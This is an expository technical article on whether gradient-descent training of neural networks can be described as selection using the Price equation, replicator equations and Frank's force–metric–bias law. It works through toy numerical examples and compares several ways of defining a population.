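# Applying the Price equation and selection models to gradient descent and neural network training

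## The Price equation, selection models and gradient training

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average into the part caused by some members becoming more common than others and the part caused by changes in the members themselves. George Price published a version for gene frequencies in 1970. Several authors have since used the equation and the closely related replicator equations to describe how neural networks learn.

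Training a neural network does not look much like natural selection. A training program uses calculus to find a small change to the network's numerical settings that would reduce its error, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing reproduces or dies, and usually only one network exists throughout, so it is not obvious what we gain by calling the process selection.

Price (1995), *The Nature of Selection*, a manuscript written around 1971 and published two decades after Price's death, argued that selection also occurs outside biology. Its examples include pure crystals, which grow in a solution while impure ones dissolve, and trial-and-error learning, which Price wrote "is simply learning by selection". His model case was a row of flasks holding solutions of different strength. A chemist pours some liquid from each flask into a matching beaker, and if she pours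 more from the strong solutions, the average concentration is higher in the beakers than it was in the flasks. Price defined selection as any process that produces a corresponding set, like the beakers, provided that the amounts depend in some non-random way on the property of interest. The definition does not mention copying or anyone's preferences.

So the absence of copying does not rule out a selection account of training. But such an account needs a set of members whose amounts can change, and a single network does not obviously have one.

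### Deriving the equation

Suppose a population contains several types, labelled by i. Type i has frequency qᵢ and a value θᵢ of some measurable property, and the frequencies sum to one. After one step, these become qᵢ′ and θᵢ′. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, specifies that qᵢ′ is the fraction of the new population that descends from type i, whatever those descendants now look like. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, gives the example of a parent 160 cm tall whose child grows to 170 cm because of a mutation but still counts towards the 160 cm type.

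The relative fitness of a type, wᵢ, is its frequency after the step divided by its frequency before, so that qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ. Mean relative fitness is always one, because both sets of frequencies sum to one. The derivation then takes three lines:

Δ(mean θ) = Σ qᵢ′θᵢ′ − Σ qᵢθᵢ

= Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(θᵢ′ − θᵢ)

= Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

The top line defines the change in an average. The middle line adds and subtracts Σ qᵢ′θᵢ and regroups. The last line replaces qᵢ′ with wᵢqᵢ. The sum over frequency changes then becomes E(wθ) − E(θ), which is the covariance of fitness and value because mean fitness is one. The other sum becomes the average change in value, weighted by fitness. These averages use the original frequencies.

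Cov(w, θ) is the selection term. It is positive when types with high values of θ increase in frequency. E(w Δθ) is the transmission term, a name that comes from genetics, where offspring may differ from their parents. It covers every cause of change other than the change in frequencies.

To illustrate the two terms, suppose three types have the values 1, 2 and 3, and fitness is proportional to value.

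| Value θ | Frequency before | Relative fitness w | Frequency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 1.176 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 1.765 | 0.353 |

The mean rises from 1.70 to about 2.06. No type changes its value, so the selection term accounts for the whole rise of 0.36. If every copy also loses 0.1 during the step, the transmission term is −0.1 and the mean ends at about 1.96. Fitness weighting doesn't affect the transmission term here because every type loses the same amount. If each copy lost a tenth of its value instead, the weighting would change the transmission term from −0.17, a tenth of the mean before selection, to about −0.21, a tenth of the mean after selection.

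The equation holds for any change because its derivation uses only definitions, and critics have criticized it for this. Nowak and Highfield, in a 2011 book, called it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should always score one more goal than its opponent. Frank replies that he used the word "tautology" himself in 1995, meaning an exact equivalence between two expressions for one quantity, and that much useful mathematics consists of such equivalences. He also concedes that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through repeated rounds of selection. In the example, a second round under the same fitness rule gives a selection term of about 0.31. Calculating that number requires the full list of new frequencies and a rule for fitness, because the first round's means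 and covariance are not enough to determine it.

Both sides have a point, and the critics' point has a practical consequence for neural networks. Every change in an average has Price's form, so being able to write a training step in that form is no evidence that training is a kind of selection. The substantive claims are about what the members of the population are and what determines their fitness.

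### Replicator and replicator–mutator equations

The replicator equation makes claims of that further kind. It describes a population in continuous time, and each type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's mean fitness:

dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here fᵢ is the fitness of type i, expressed as a growth rate, and f̄ is the population average of fᵢ. A type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. If the values θᵢ stay fixed, the mean of θ changes at the rate Cov(f, θ), which is Price's selection term in continuous time. Unlike the Price equation, this model requires the modeller to specify the fitness function beforehand. That function and the starting frequencies determine how the population changes from then on, so observations can contradict the model.

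A type that begins with frequency zero stays at zero under this equation, however fit it might have been. The replicator–mutator equation adds a source of novelty. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, state it for traits that vary continuously, where a density ρ(θ) takes the place of the list of frequencies. In the simplest case, where mutation consists of small random steps that are equally likely in every direction, it reads

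∂ρ/∂t = ρ(f − f̄) + D∇²ρ

The constant D sets the strength of mutation. The operator ∇² measures how far the density at a point falls below the density around it, so the mutation term moves density from crowded regions to sparse ones. This kind of mutation widens the population's spread without changing its mean, which gives selection more variation to act on. Biologists also call the equation the Crow–Kimura equation. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations*, solve it exactly for quadratic fitness, where fitness falls with the square of the distance from an optimum. Their solutions cover both fixed and moving optima.

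These equations also describe one form of learning in which nothing reproduces. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses and revises the probabilities as data arrive. The hypotheses correspond to types, their probabilities to frequencies, and their likelihoods to fitness, where a hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Each revision is then exactly one step of a discrete-time replicator equation without mutation. Pathiraja and Wacker trace this correspondence to work published around 2009 and extend it to continuous time. A hypothesis gains probability because it predicted the data better than the average hypothesis did. The equations are easy to apply here because Bayesian inference starts with a population of competing hypotheses, which gradient training does not provide.

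### From gene frequencies to learning algorithms

Lachmann recounts in *The Price Equation* that Price first drew public attention in 1955 with an article in *Science* against claims of experimental proof for extrasensory perception, and that he took up evolution after moving to the United Kingdom in 1967. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave the covariance formula for gene frequencies and noted that it applies outside genetics, for instance to the difference in mean IQ between the students who start a course and those who finish it. A 1972 paper gave the equation its full statistical form and made it possible to extend it to nested populations, such as individuals within groups. Quantitative geneticists already knew the covariance, since Robertson had published a version in 1966. Lande's equation for traits, a standard tool in the same field, rewrites the selection term as the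 covariance matrix of the traits times the slopes of fitness on each trait. In the example above, that is a variance of 0.61 times a slope of 0.588, which again gives 0.36. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, has developed the Price equation since the 1990s and connected it to information theory. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, extends this work to machine learning with a general formula for updates, the force–metric–bias law, that covers both natural selection and gradient descent.

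### How gradient training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable settings, called weights. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces an output. Here θ denotes the list of weights, so a network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space. The loss, L(θ), measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. Frank's 2025 article instead uses performance, U = −L, because biologists are used to fitness as something that increases.

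Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the program moves every weight a little way against its slope:

Δθ = −η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. If the step is short enough and the gradient is not zero, the loss goes down.

A network with a single weight, θ, illustrates this. Suppose the training data consist of two examples with target weights of 2 and 4, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between θ and its target. The average loss then has slope θ − 3. Gradient descent starting at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 has a slope of −2 and moves to 1.2, where the slope is −1.8, and then to 1.38. Further steps bring θ gradually closer to 3, which minimizes the average loss.

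Real training sets are too large for a program to compute the full gradient at every step, so stochastic gradient descent uses a random sample, the minibatch. In the toy case with a minibatch of one, the program at θ = 1 computes a slope of either −1 or −3. It moves to 1.1 or 1.3, and on average to 1.2, as before. The error around that average is the minibatch noise. It does not disappear at the best compromise, θ = 3, because one example still pulls the weight down and the other pulls it up. With a fixed learning rate, the weight jitters around 3 indefinitely.

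Many training programs also apply weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Engineers add it because networks with smaller weights often perform better on data they were not trained on. The update becomes Δθ = −η(∇L + λθ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 0.5 and the full gradient, the pull towards zero cancels the pull of the data at 2, so the toy weight settles there rather than at 3.

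The Price equation applies to each of these steps, but only trivially. A population consisting of one weight vector has one type, whose frequency is one before and after the step. Its relative fitness is one, the covariance is zero, and the transmission term contains the entire update. On this literal reading, gradient descent involves no selection. A nonzero selection term requires a population with more than one type, such as an imagined set of networks with slightly different weights, or the circuits inside one network, which are groups of weights that together compute an identifiable function.

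### Three senses of "optimized for"

Much of the interest in selection accounts comes from the hope of learning what a trained network is optimized for. People use "optimized for" in at least three senses, and an argument that holds for one can easily fail for another.

In the narrowest sense, a network is optimized for the quantity its update rule follows. This is the loss, plus anything else the engineers have written into the update, and anyone can find it in the training code.

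The phrase can also mean the quantity that the outcome of training maximizes. The toy weight with decay settles at 2, where the average loss is 1.0, even though the loss at 3 is only 0.5. Training therefore minimized the loss on the data plus a penalty of θ²/4, rather than the loss alone. The penalty is easy to derive here because the loss is simple and the gradient is exact. In a real run, noise, early stopping and a poor starting point can all affect where the weights end up, and there may be no simple quantity that the final weights maximize. In a population, too, the outcome can differ from what performance alone would produce. Frank's 2025 article points out that when a constraint acts alongside performance, relative fitness still describes how the frequencies changed but no longer matches relative performance.

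In the most demanding sense, a goal is an internal state that encodes a target and that the network uses to choose its outputs. Suppose engineers train a network to steer through mazes where every exit is beside a green door. The trained network might represent the exit and head for it, or it might represent the green door instead. It might also represent no target and just have good turning habits. All of these networks could have the same loss on the training mazes and come from the same update rule.

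We cannot tell from the selection term which of these networks training has produced. Price describes a prospector who selects ore by the visible colour of gold, in a mineral where silver accompanies the gold. The silver content of the collection rises too, and the covariance for silver is as real as the covariance for gold, though the prospector never looked for silver. The prospector at least has a goal that somebody could ask about. Price deliberately left such goals out of his definition of selection, following Hartley's 1928 definition of information, which ignores what a message means. Price's definition can therefore cover crystals and flasks, but evidence for a goal inside a network has to come from somewhere other than the selection term.

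## Deciding what counts as the population

A selection account needs a population, which a modeller can define in several ways. Researchers can train many networks independently and treat each run as a member. They can also imagine a population of mutants, networks whose weights differ slightly from the current ones. Alternatively, the members can be the circuits inside one network, or the different answers it might give, with each answer's probability as its frequency. A modeller can also accept that there is only one weight vector and do without a population. Even for a network with a single weight, this choice determines whether a training step counts as selection.

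### One step, two accounts

The loss L = θ²/2 has slope θ and is lowest when the weight θ is zero. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore shrinks the weight by a tenth at each step.

Two independent runs start at θ = 1 and θ = 3. After one step they are at 0.9 and 2.7, and their mean has fallen from 2 to 1.8. No run was copied or removed, so each still makes up half of the population. Both therefore have a relative fitness of one, and the selection term is zero. The transmission term is the average of −0.1 and −0.3, which accounts for the whole change of −0.2.

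Now take a single network at θ = 2 and imagine mutants spread symmetrically around it with variance σ². Suppose that relative fitness falls linearly with loss, w = 1 − β(L − L̄), where L̄ is the average loss in the cloud and β sets the strength of selection. A mutant with weight 2 + δ has a loss of 2 + 2δ + δ²/2. The selection term is then

Cov(w, θ) = −β Cov(2δ + δ²/2, δ) = −2βσ²

The δ² part contributes nothing because the cloud is symmetric. If βσ² = 0.1, the selection term is −0.2, and the transmission term is zero because each mutant keeps its own weight. A gradient step from θ = 2 with learning rate βσ² also changes the weight by −0.2.

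The smallest such cloud has two mutants. If they are at 1 and 3, where the two runs started, and β is 0.1, their losses are 0.5 and 4.5 and their relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8.

| Population | Weights after the step | Frequencies after the step | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network at 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Two runs at 1 and 3 | 0.9 and 2.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
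| Two mutants at 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

The mean goes from 2 to 1.8 in every row, so we cannot use it to determine which account is right. For the two runs, we can determine this by inspecting them, since their weights have changed and their number has not. We cannot inspect the mutants, because the training program never creates them.

### Independent runs

If the population is an ensemble of training runs, its members are real rather than hypothetical. They differ because their starting weights and minibatches are random, and we can count how many end up with a given property. But ordinary training doesn't select among runs, because no run is copied or dropped for its performance.

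Suppose an engineer adds that missing part and, after the step, keeps copies of the two runs in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4. The selection term is now −0.2, and the transmission term is −0.18 because the run with the smaller step has more weight. The mean falls to 1.62. The engineer's copying makes this a real case of selection among networks.

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) uses a similar reweighting to derive optimization algorithms from population genetics. Grimmer divides an asexual population into sub-populations, lets each evolve separately, and then merges them, multiplying each one's weight by its average fitness. The result matches the evolution of the whole population exactly, but only if the fitness weights are included. Because asexual lineages never interbreed, the modeller can draw the boundaries between sub-populations anywhere, and Grimmer calls the division "merely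 an analytic bookkeeping device".

Each of Grimmer's lineages is itself a narrow cloud, whose average moves because its fitter members multiply. If the runs at 1 and 3 were each the centre of such a cloud, with βσ² = 0.1, selection within the clouds would produce the moves of −0.1 and −0.3. An analysis that compares only the two runs would still count both moves as transmission. A modeller therefore has to specify the level at which members are defined before calling a change selection or transmission.

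Grimmer also gives a case in which this choice changes the answer to a causal question: whether drift helped the first individual to escape from a maze. A population lives in the maze's flat corridors, where fitness is constant, and the walls kill anything that touches them. One exit leads to a region of higher fitness. A single lineage gets out by wandering at random, which biologists call genetic drift. The total population gets out without drift, because mutation spreads it steadily along the corridors until part of it reaches the exit, at a time determined by the starting point and the mutation rate. Grimmer concludes that drift helped from the lineage's perspective but not from the population's.

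### Imagined mutants

The argument for treating the mutant cloud as the population is that it gives the gradient a meaning in terms of selection. The slope of the loss indicates which nearby networks would do better, and several proofs show that small random mutations followed by selection approximate gradient descent. Some algorithms actually create the cloud. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* describes one, CMA-ES, which samples weight vectors around the current one, ranks them by performance and moves towards the best, with each vector's performance determining how much it counts.

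Ordinary training calculates the slope directly, without testing nearby parameter values. Frank acknowledges that to treat a single weight vector as a population, we have to "create a notion of alternative parameter values", and that we are free to choose how much weight each alternative gets. The toy example allows the same freedom. Mutants at 1.5 and 2.5 with β = 0.4 also bring the mean to 1.8, so the training step fits either set of mutants and can't be used to choose between them.

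The freedom to choose the population is limited, though, because selection among existing members cannot move the mean past the best member. With mutants at 1.9 and 2.1, for example, the formula would need β = 10 and would give the worse mutant an impossible fitness of −1. A narrowly spread population can match gradient descent only if the steps are small, or if each step corresponds to several rounds of mutation and selection.

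Frank also proposes a population spread out over time. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps running averages of past gradients, and Frank treats the weight vectors that the network has passed through as the population behind those averages. Unlike the mutants, these vectors did exist, but they existed one after another and each was made from the one before, so it is hard to see them as competitors.

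### No population

Many readers will find this artificial. The forum post *optimisation selective versus predictive* lists gradient descent among selective processes, and one commenter objects that it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition. Another replies that gradient descent could be selecting among all the possible local steps, with the slope determining which step wins. These steps are the mutant cloud again, with each mutant described by its position relative to the current weights. The objection still holds, because the program calculates the winning step without comparing the candidates.

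If gradient descent has no population, its closest biological comparison may be a single organism. An answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) suggests the bacterium *E. coli*, which spends more time swimming roughly straight when it meets more attractants and otherwise tumbles at random. It finds food this way within one lifetime. CuriousApe11 suggests that natural selection corresponds to the search for architectures and learning rules, while gradient descent corresponds to a learning rule that such a search has produced. The members of the population would then be the rival designs that engineers try, and a single training run would be an event in the life of one member.

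Frank, too, drops the population after deriving the form of the update from the Price equation, reasoning that the slope and the metric are enough to calculate the step. The formula can then be used for a single network, but the account no longer includes the population that made the step a case of selection.

### Answers as members

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt. These answers can be treated as a population, with their probabilities as frequencies, since the probabilities sum to one and shift during training. Reinforcement learning also provides a natural measure of fitness, because it scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The modeller does not have to invent the members of this population, since the model can produce any of them.

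*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which this population is easy to observe. The members of the population are policies, or consistent ways of answering. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two invented characters who give their names and then respond to multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The trained model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B.

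In Price's terms, Alice's frequency doubled and Bob's went to zero. If neither policy changed, selection alone should also have doubled the accuracy on A. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the smaller increase they measured to always taking the model's most probable output, which exaggerated small imbalances between the two names. In preliminary runs that sampled outputs according to their probabilities, accuracy rose from about 0.30 to 0.60, as we would expect if training changed how often Alice appeared without changing her answers.

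The experiment is good evidence that training can work this way, but the researchers designed the model so that it would. An ordinary model doesn't come with a list of its policies, and training may change the policies as well as their frequencies.

Even with fixed policies, the frequencies need not follow the replicator equation. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse a mixture in which each policy i has an adjustable score sᵢ, and its frequency qᵢ is proportional to the exponential of that score. Gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ changes the scores at the rate

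dsᵢ/dt = qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the policy's expected reward. A policy's growth thus depends on how common it already is. Of two policies that share the highest reward, the more common one pulls further ahead, whereas under the replicator equation two equally fit types keep the same ratio for ever.

A modeller also has to decide what counts as one answer. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which turn noise into text over many steps. Several paths can lead to the same finished answer, and they all earn the same reward because the reward depends only on that answer. Yet a path that the model happens to sample slightly more often early in training gets more updates, becomes more likely, and so gets still more updates. This shift between paths changes the frequencies a great deal if the members of the population are paths, but not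 at all if they are finished answers. It resembles genetic drift, in which chance alone favours one of several equally fit types, except that here an early lead reinforces itself.

### Circuits as members

The last candidate population is within the network's weights. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes the random starting weights of a large network as a pool of "weight patterns", each a group of connected weights with some effect on the output. Gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others. These patterns can reasonably be called competitors, since they coexist in one network and the same loss determines their updates.

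Circuits have no obvious frequency. Two circuits can share weights, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the network, and a circuit's function may change as it grows. A modeller needs a measure of each circuit's size, and then has to show that one circuit's growth causes another to shrink. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) adds that nothing in this process regenerates variation once training has used up the initial variation. On that view, training can select among the patterns present by chance at the start, but it cannot repeat the cycle of variation and selection as evolution does.

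### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard three conditions for natural selection in 1970: individuals must vary, the variants must differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in fitness. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) states the third condition more strictly, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires the population to retain its variation without developmental bias, which would push offspring away from their parents in a consistent direction.

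The two independent runs vary, but they fail the other conditions. Neither run is more successful than the other, and each step pushes both weights towards zero, which is about as strong as a bias in inheritance can be. The imagined mutants meet every condition because the modeller stipulated it. Alice and Bob come closest to meeting the conditions on the evidence, if we accept a rise in probability in place of reproduction.

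*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. Arthur's conditions are that a system's features vary at random, that some states persist longer than others, and that a state's persistence resembles that of recent states. The main example is a single combination lock, never copied, with 23 lettered wheels and a target phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase by luck, but only about ten minutes if they stop each wheel when it shows the right letter.

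Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection on the same grounds. Random minibatches make the weights vary. The loss is steeper far from the optimum, so weights there change quickly, while weights near the optimum change slowly and persist. In the toy network, a weight of 3 moves by 0.3 in one step and a weight of 0.1 moves by 0.01. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the previous one.

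Arthur raises the objection that this variation is not really random, because the gradient directs it. Arthur replies that including biased forms of search does little harm, and compares the case to selective breeding, where people control the variation in the offspring and Lewontin's conditions still hold. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but cannot direct their mutations towards longer wool, whereas the gradient determines the direction of the change itself. Grimmer instead requires strictly blind mutation, which excludes even algorithms that learn from past successes where to look next. Arthur puts little weight on the example, saying that it is there mostly "to stimulate ideas".

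A weight on a flat stretch of high loss also persists because it hardly moves, so Arthur's definition would count its position as an adaptation despite the high loss. Exact gradient descent, as in the −0.2 example, has no random variation, so it fails Arthur's first condition even though it follows the same slope. Arthur's sense of selection is also separate from Price's, so training a single network can be cumulative selection in Arthur's sense even though Price's equation assigns all of the change to transmission.

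Anyone who describes a training run as selection should therefore be able to answer four questions:

1. What are the members? They might be runs, mutants, answers or circuits, and it matters whether they exist or the modeller has imagined them.
2. What does the process copy? If it copies nothing, the account has to say what takes the place of copying, such as a rise in probability or growth in size.
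3. What is fitness? It needs a definition apart from the observed change in frequency, such as loss or reward.
4. What changes in transmission? A run's weights move at every step, and a policy or circuit may alter while its share grows.

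## Writing a gradient update in the terms of the Price equation

Once a modeller has chosen a population, the next job is to turn its fitness differences into a formula for the training step. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* derives one, the force–metric–bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the vector of slopes of performance with respect to each weight. The metric M is a matrix that multiplies the force to set how far it moves the weights in each direction. The bias b covers systematic changes that do not come from the force, and ξ is random noise with a mean of zero. Frank derives the formula by rewriting the two terms of the Price equation, adding the noise, and reducing the population to a single weight vector.

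### Force and metric

Frank begins with the selection term, Cov(w, θ), for a population whose members differ in one weight. He fits a straight line to the members' relative fitness by least squares:

wᵢ = constant + fθᵢ + ζᵢ

The slope f is the change in fitness per unit of θ, and ζᵢ is the part of member i's fitness that the line misses. Least squares always leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with θ, so they drop out of the covariance, however badly the line fits:

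Cov(w, θ) = f Var(θ)

With several weights, f becomes a list of partial regression coefficients, each giving the slope for one weight with the others held constant. The variance becomes the covariance matrix M, which has the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of weights elsewhere. The selection term is then Mf, which is Lande's equation from quantitative genetics in different notation.

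The fit requires a definition of relative fitness, and Frank uses performance rescaled so that the population's mean is one. This works when performance is positive, but U = −L usually is not. The mutants at 1 and 3 in the earlier example had losses of 0.5 and 4.5, so their performances were −0.5 and −4.5. Dividing these by their mean of −2.5 would give the worse mutant a fitness of 1.8 and the better one 0.2. The modeller therefore has to convert loss into fitness another way, such as by using the linear rule w = 1 − β(L − L̄) or making fitness proportional to e^U. The conversion also sets the strength of selection, which becomes part of the learning rate in gradient descent.

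### Bias and noise

Frank treats the transmission term in a similar way. Because mean relative fitness is one, E(w Δθ) equals Cov(w, Δθ) plus the plain average of the changes, which he calls γ. Regressing fitness on the changes gives a slope, here called h, and the covariance becomes that slope times the variance of the changes. With several weights, the result is

b = Ch + γ

where C is the covariance matrix of the changes. The first part is nonzero when the members that change in a particular way are also fitter or less fit than average.

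In the example of two training runs with weights of 1 and 3, gradient descent changed the weights by −0.1 and −0.3, and an engineer then copied the runs in proportions that gave them relative fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8. The weights have a variance of 1 and fitness falls by 0.2 per unit of weight, so Mf is −0.2. The average change, γ, is also −0.2. The fitter run's weight fell less, so h is positive. Its value is 2 and the variance of the changes is 0.01, so Ch is 0.02. The bias, γ + Ch, is therefore −0.18. Adding Mf gives a total change of −0.38, which moves the mean weight from 2 to 1.62, as before.

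The Price equation has no third term, so Frank adds the noise separately. He usually writes it as √D ε, where ε is standard random noise and the matrix D determines its size in each direction. Langevin methods add noise to the gradient and set D = 2ηM, so the noise is largest in the directions where the metric also allows long steps. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the minibatches, and its variance is inversely proportional to their size.

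Adding noise changes the meaning of the other terms. Frank defines w by the frequency changes that actually happened, so if one type spreads by luck, the covariance already includes that luck, and a separate noise term would count it twice. The formula makes sense only if Mf and b describe the average effects of selection and transmission, and ξ is the departure from that average. The law is then a model of chance as well as an identity, and the modeller has to justify the choice of D.

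### The same force with three metrics

Consider a network with two weights and the performance function

U = −(θ₁² + 10θ₂²)/2

Performance is highest at (0, 0) and curves ten times as sharply along θ₂ as along θ₁. At the point (1, 1), performance is −5.5 and the force is f = (−1, −10). The step depends on the metric:

| Method | Diagonal of M | Step | New position | New performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
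| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | (−0.1, −1) | (0.9, 0) | −0.405 |
| Newton's method | 1, 0.1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Population with variances 0.5 and 0.02 | 0.5, 0.02 | (−0.5, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.8) | −3.325 |

Gradient descent multiplies the slope in each direction by the same learning rate, so it moves mainly along the steep direction. Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature in that direction and reaches the optimum in one step. The population moves furthest along θ₁, where the slope is gentle, because its members hardly differ in θ₂ and selection can therefore change θ₂ only slightly.

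The off-diagonal entries of M also affect the step. If the two weights covary by 0.05 in the population, the step becomes (−1, −0.25). Members with a high θ₂ also tend to have a high θ₁, so selection against high θ₂ also lowers θ₁, and θ₁ moves twice as far under the same force.

To justify dividing by curvature, Frank argues that each step involves a trade-off. The step Δθ gains about f·Δθ in performance, and Frank subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the distance moved, ΔθᵀM⁻¹Δθ/2. The step that maximizes the gain minus the penalty is Mf. If M⁻¹ is the curvature of the performance surface, the penalty is the amount by which the surface bends away from its initial slope, and the formula yields Newton's method. Frank wrote in the preprint that any learning algorithm faces this trade-off, but changed "any" to "many" in the journal version, published in October 2025.

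Some other metrics also improve performance. If M is positive definite, which means that xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero vector x, then the gain fᵀMf is positive whenever the force f is not zero. However, fᵀMf is an accurate measure of the gain only for short steps. For the population in the table, fᵀMf is 2.5, while performance improved by 2.175.

### Classifying the algorithms

Frank sorts many standard training algorithms by their metric and bias. In the table below, the force is always the gradient of performance, g = ∇U, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of U. The running averages are m_t = (1 − u)g_t + u m_{t−1} for the gradient and v_t = (1 − s)g_t² + s v_{t−1} for its square, taken separately for each weight.

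| Algorithm | Update Δθ | Metric M | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ηg | ηI | 0 |
| Newton's method | (−H)⁻¹g | (−H)⁻¹ | 0 |
| Mirror descent, for small steps | ηH_φ⁻¹g | ηH_φ⁻¹ | 0 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | η(g − λθ) | ηI | −ηλθ |
| Polyak momentum | ηm_t | η(1 − u)I | ηu m_{t−1} |
| Adam, as Frank writes it | M m_t/(1 − u) | η/(√v_t + c), on the diagonal | M u m_{t−1}/(1 − u) |

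Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Mirror descent transforms the weights, takes its step, and then transforms them back. The designer chooses a convex function φ whose gradient defines the transformation, and the inverse of φ's Hessian becomes the metric. For one positive weight, the transformation might be the logarithm. With θ = 2, a slope of −2 and a learning rate of 0.05, the program subtracts 0.1 from log θ, and the weight falls to 1.810. The formula in the table gives 1.800, and the two results get closer as the step gets shorter.

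In the entry for Adam, Frank's terms add up to the algorithm's step multiplied by 1/(1 − u), which is a factor of ten at the common setting u = 0.9. Frank says only that the two are proportional. Including the factor 1 − u in the metric, as he does for Polyak momentum, would make the two equal.

Adam's metric also differs from inverse curvature, as Frank acknowledges. It shrinks the step for weights whose gradients have been large or noisy. In the example with two weights, if there is no momentum and v_t has settled at the current squared gradient, Adam's metric at (1, 1) is proportional to (1, 0.1), the same as Newton's. At (10, 1) both slopes are −10, so Adam moves both weights by the same amount, whereas Newton's method moves them by −10 and −1. The curvature is the same at both points, so the agreement at (1, 1) was a coincidence.

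Weight decay can be treated either as a bias or as part of the force. If we define performance as U − λ|θ|²/2, where |θ|² is the sum of the squared weights, the pull towards zero belongs to the force and the bias is zero. In a real population we could tell the two apart, because a bias shrinks every member's weights, while a force makes members with large weights rarer. For a single network, both treatments give the same update if M = ηI, so the choice between them depends on what we count as performance. With Adam's metric the updates differ, because the metric rescales a penalty inside the force but not a separate bias.

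Frank's own treatment of momentum is similarly ambiguous. For Polyak's method he puts momentum in γ, the part of the bias unrelated to performance, but for Adam he puts it in Ch, the part related to performance, and sets γ to zero. He does this even though both algorithms build momentum from the same running average of gradients.

We can't tell from a single step how much of it comes from the metric and how much from bias. Suppose an unknown algorithm at (1, 1) moves the weights by (−1, −0.5). This step fits a metric with 1 and 0.05 on its diagonal and no bias. It also fits plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a bias of (−0.9, 0.5). Any step that climbs the performance slope fits some positive-definite metric with no bias. We need the training code, or evidence from other points, to find out which description matches the algorithm.

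### Shrinking the population to one network

The last step of Frank's derivation moves the members closer together until only one weight vector remains. He states that the regression slopes then become ordinary gradients, and that other kinds of geometric curvature replace the covariance matrices. We can test both claims with the two-weight example.

Suppose that the weights in the population have independent normal distributions centred on (1, 1), and that fitness is proportional to e^U. The population remains normal after selection, and the mean of a weight with variance V and curvature a moves from 1 to exactly 1/(1 + aV).

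| Variances | Regression slopes | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.02 | −0.67 and −8.33 | −0.333 and −0.167 |
| 0.05 and 0.002 | −0.95 and −9.80 | −0.048 and −0.020 |
| 0.005 and 0.0002 | −1.00 and −9.98 | −0.005 and −0.002 |

The slopes approach the gradient, (−1, −10), as Frank says. The widest population's movement differs from the (−0.5, −0.2) in the earlier table because that calculation used the gradient at the mean, which differs from the slope across a spread-out population. But as the slopes become more accurate, the movement shrinks, and in the limit both M and Mf are zero.

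Stronger selection can make the mean of the narrowest population move as far as that of the widest. If fitness in the narrowest population is proportional to e^(100U), its mean moves by (−0.333, −0.167), the same as the widest population under the original rule. But the regression slopes are then about −67 and −833, which are not 100 times the gradient. Making the population narrower therefore does not make selection follow the gradient more closely if selection becomes stronger in proportion. A single round of selection can follow the gradient closely only if it moves the mean a small part of the way to the optimum.

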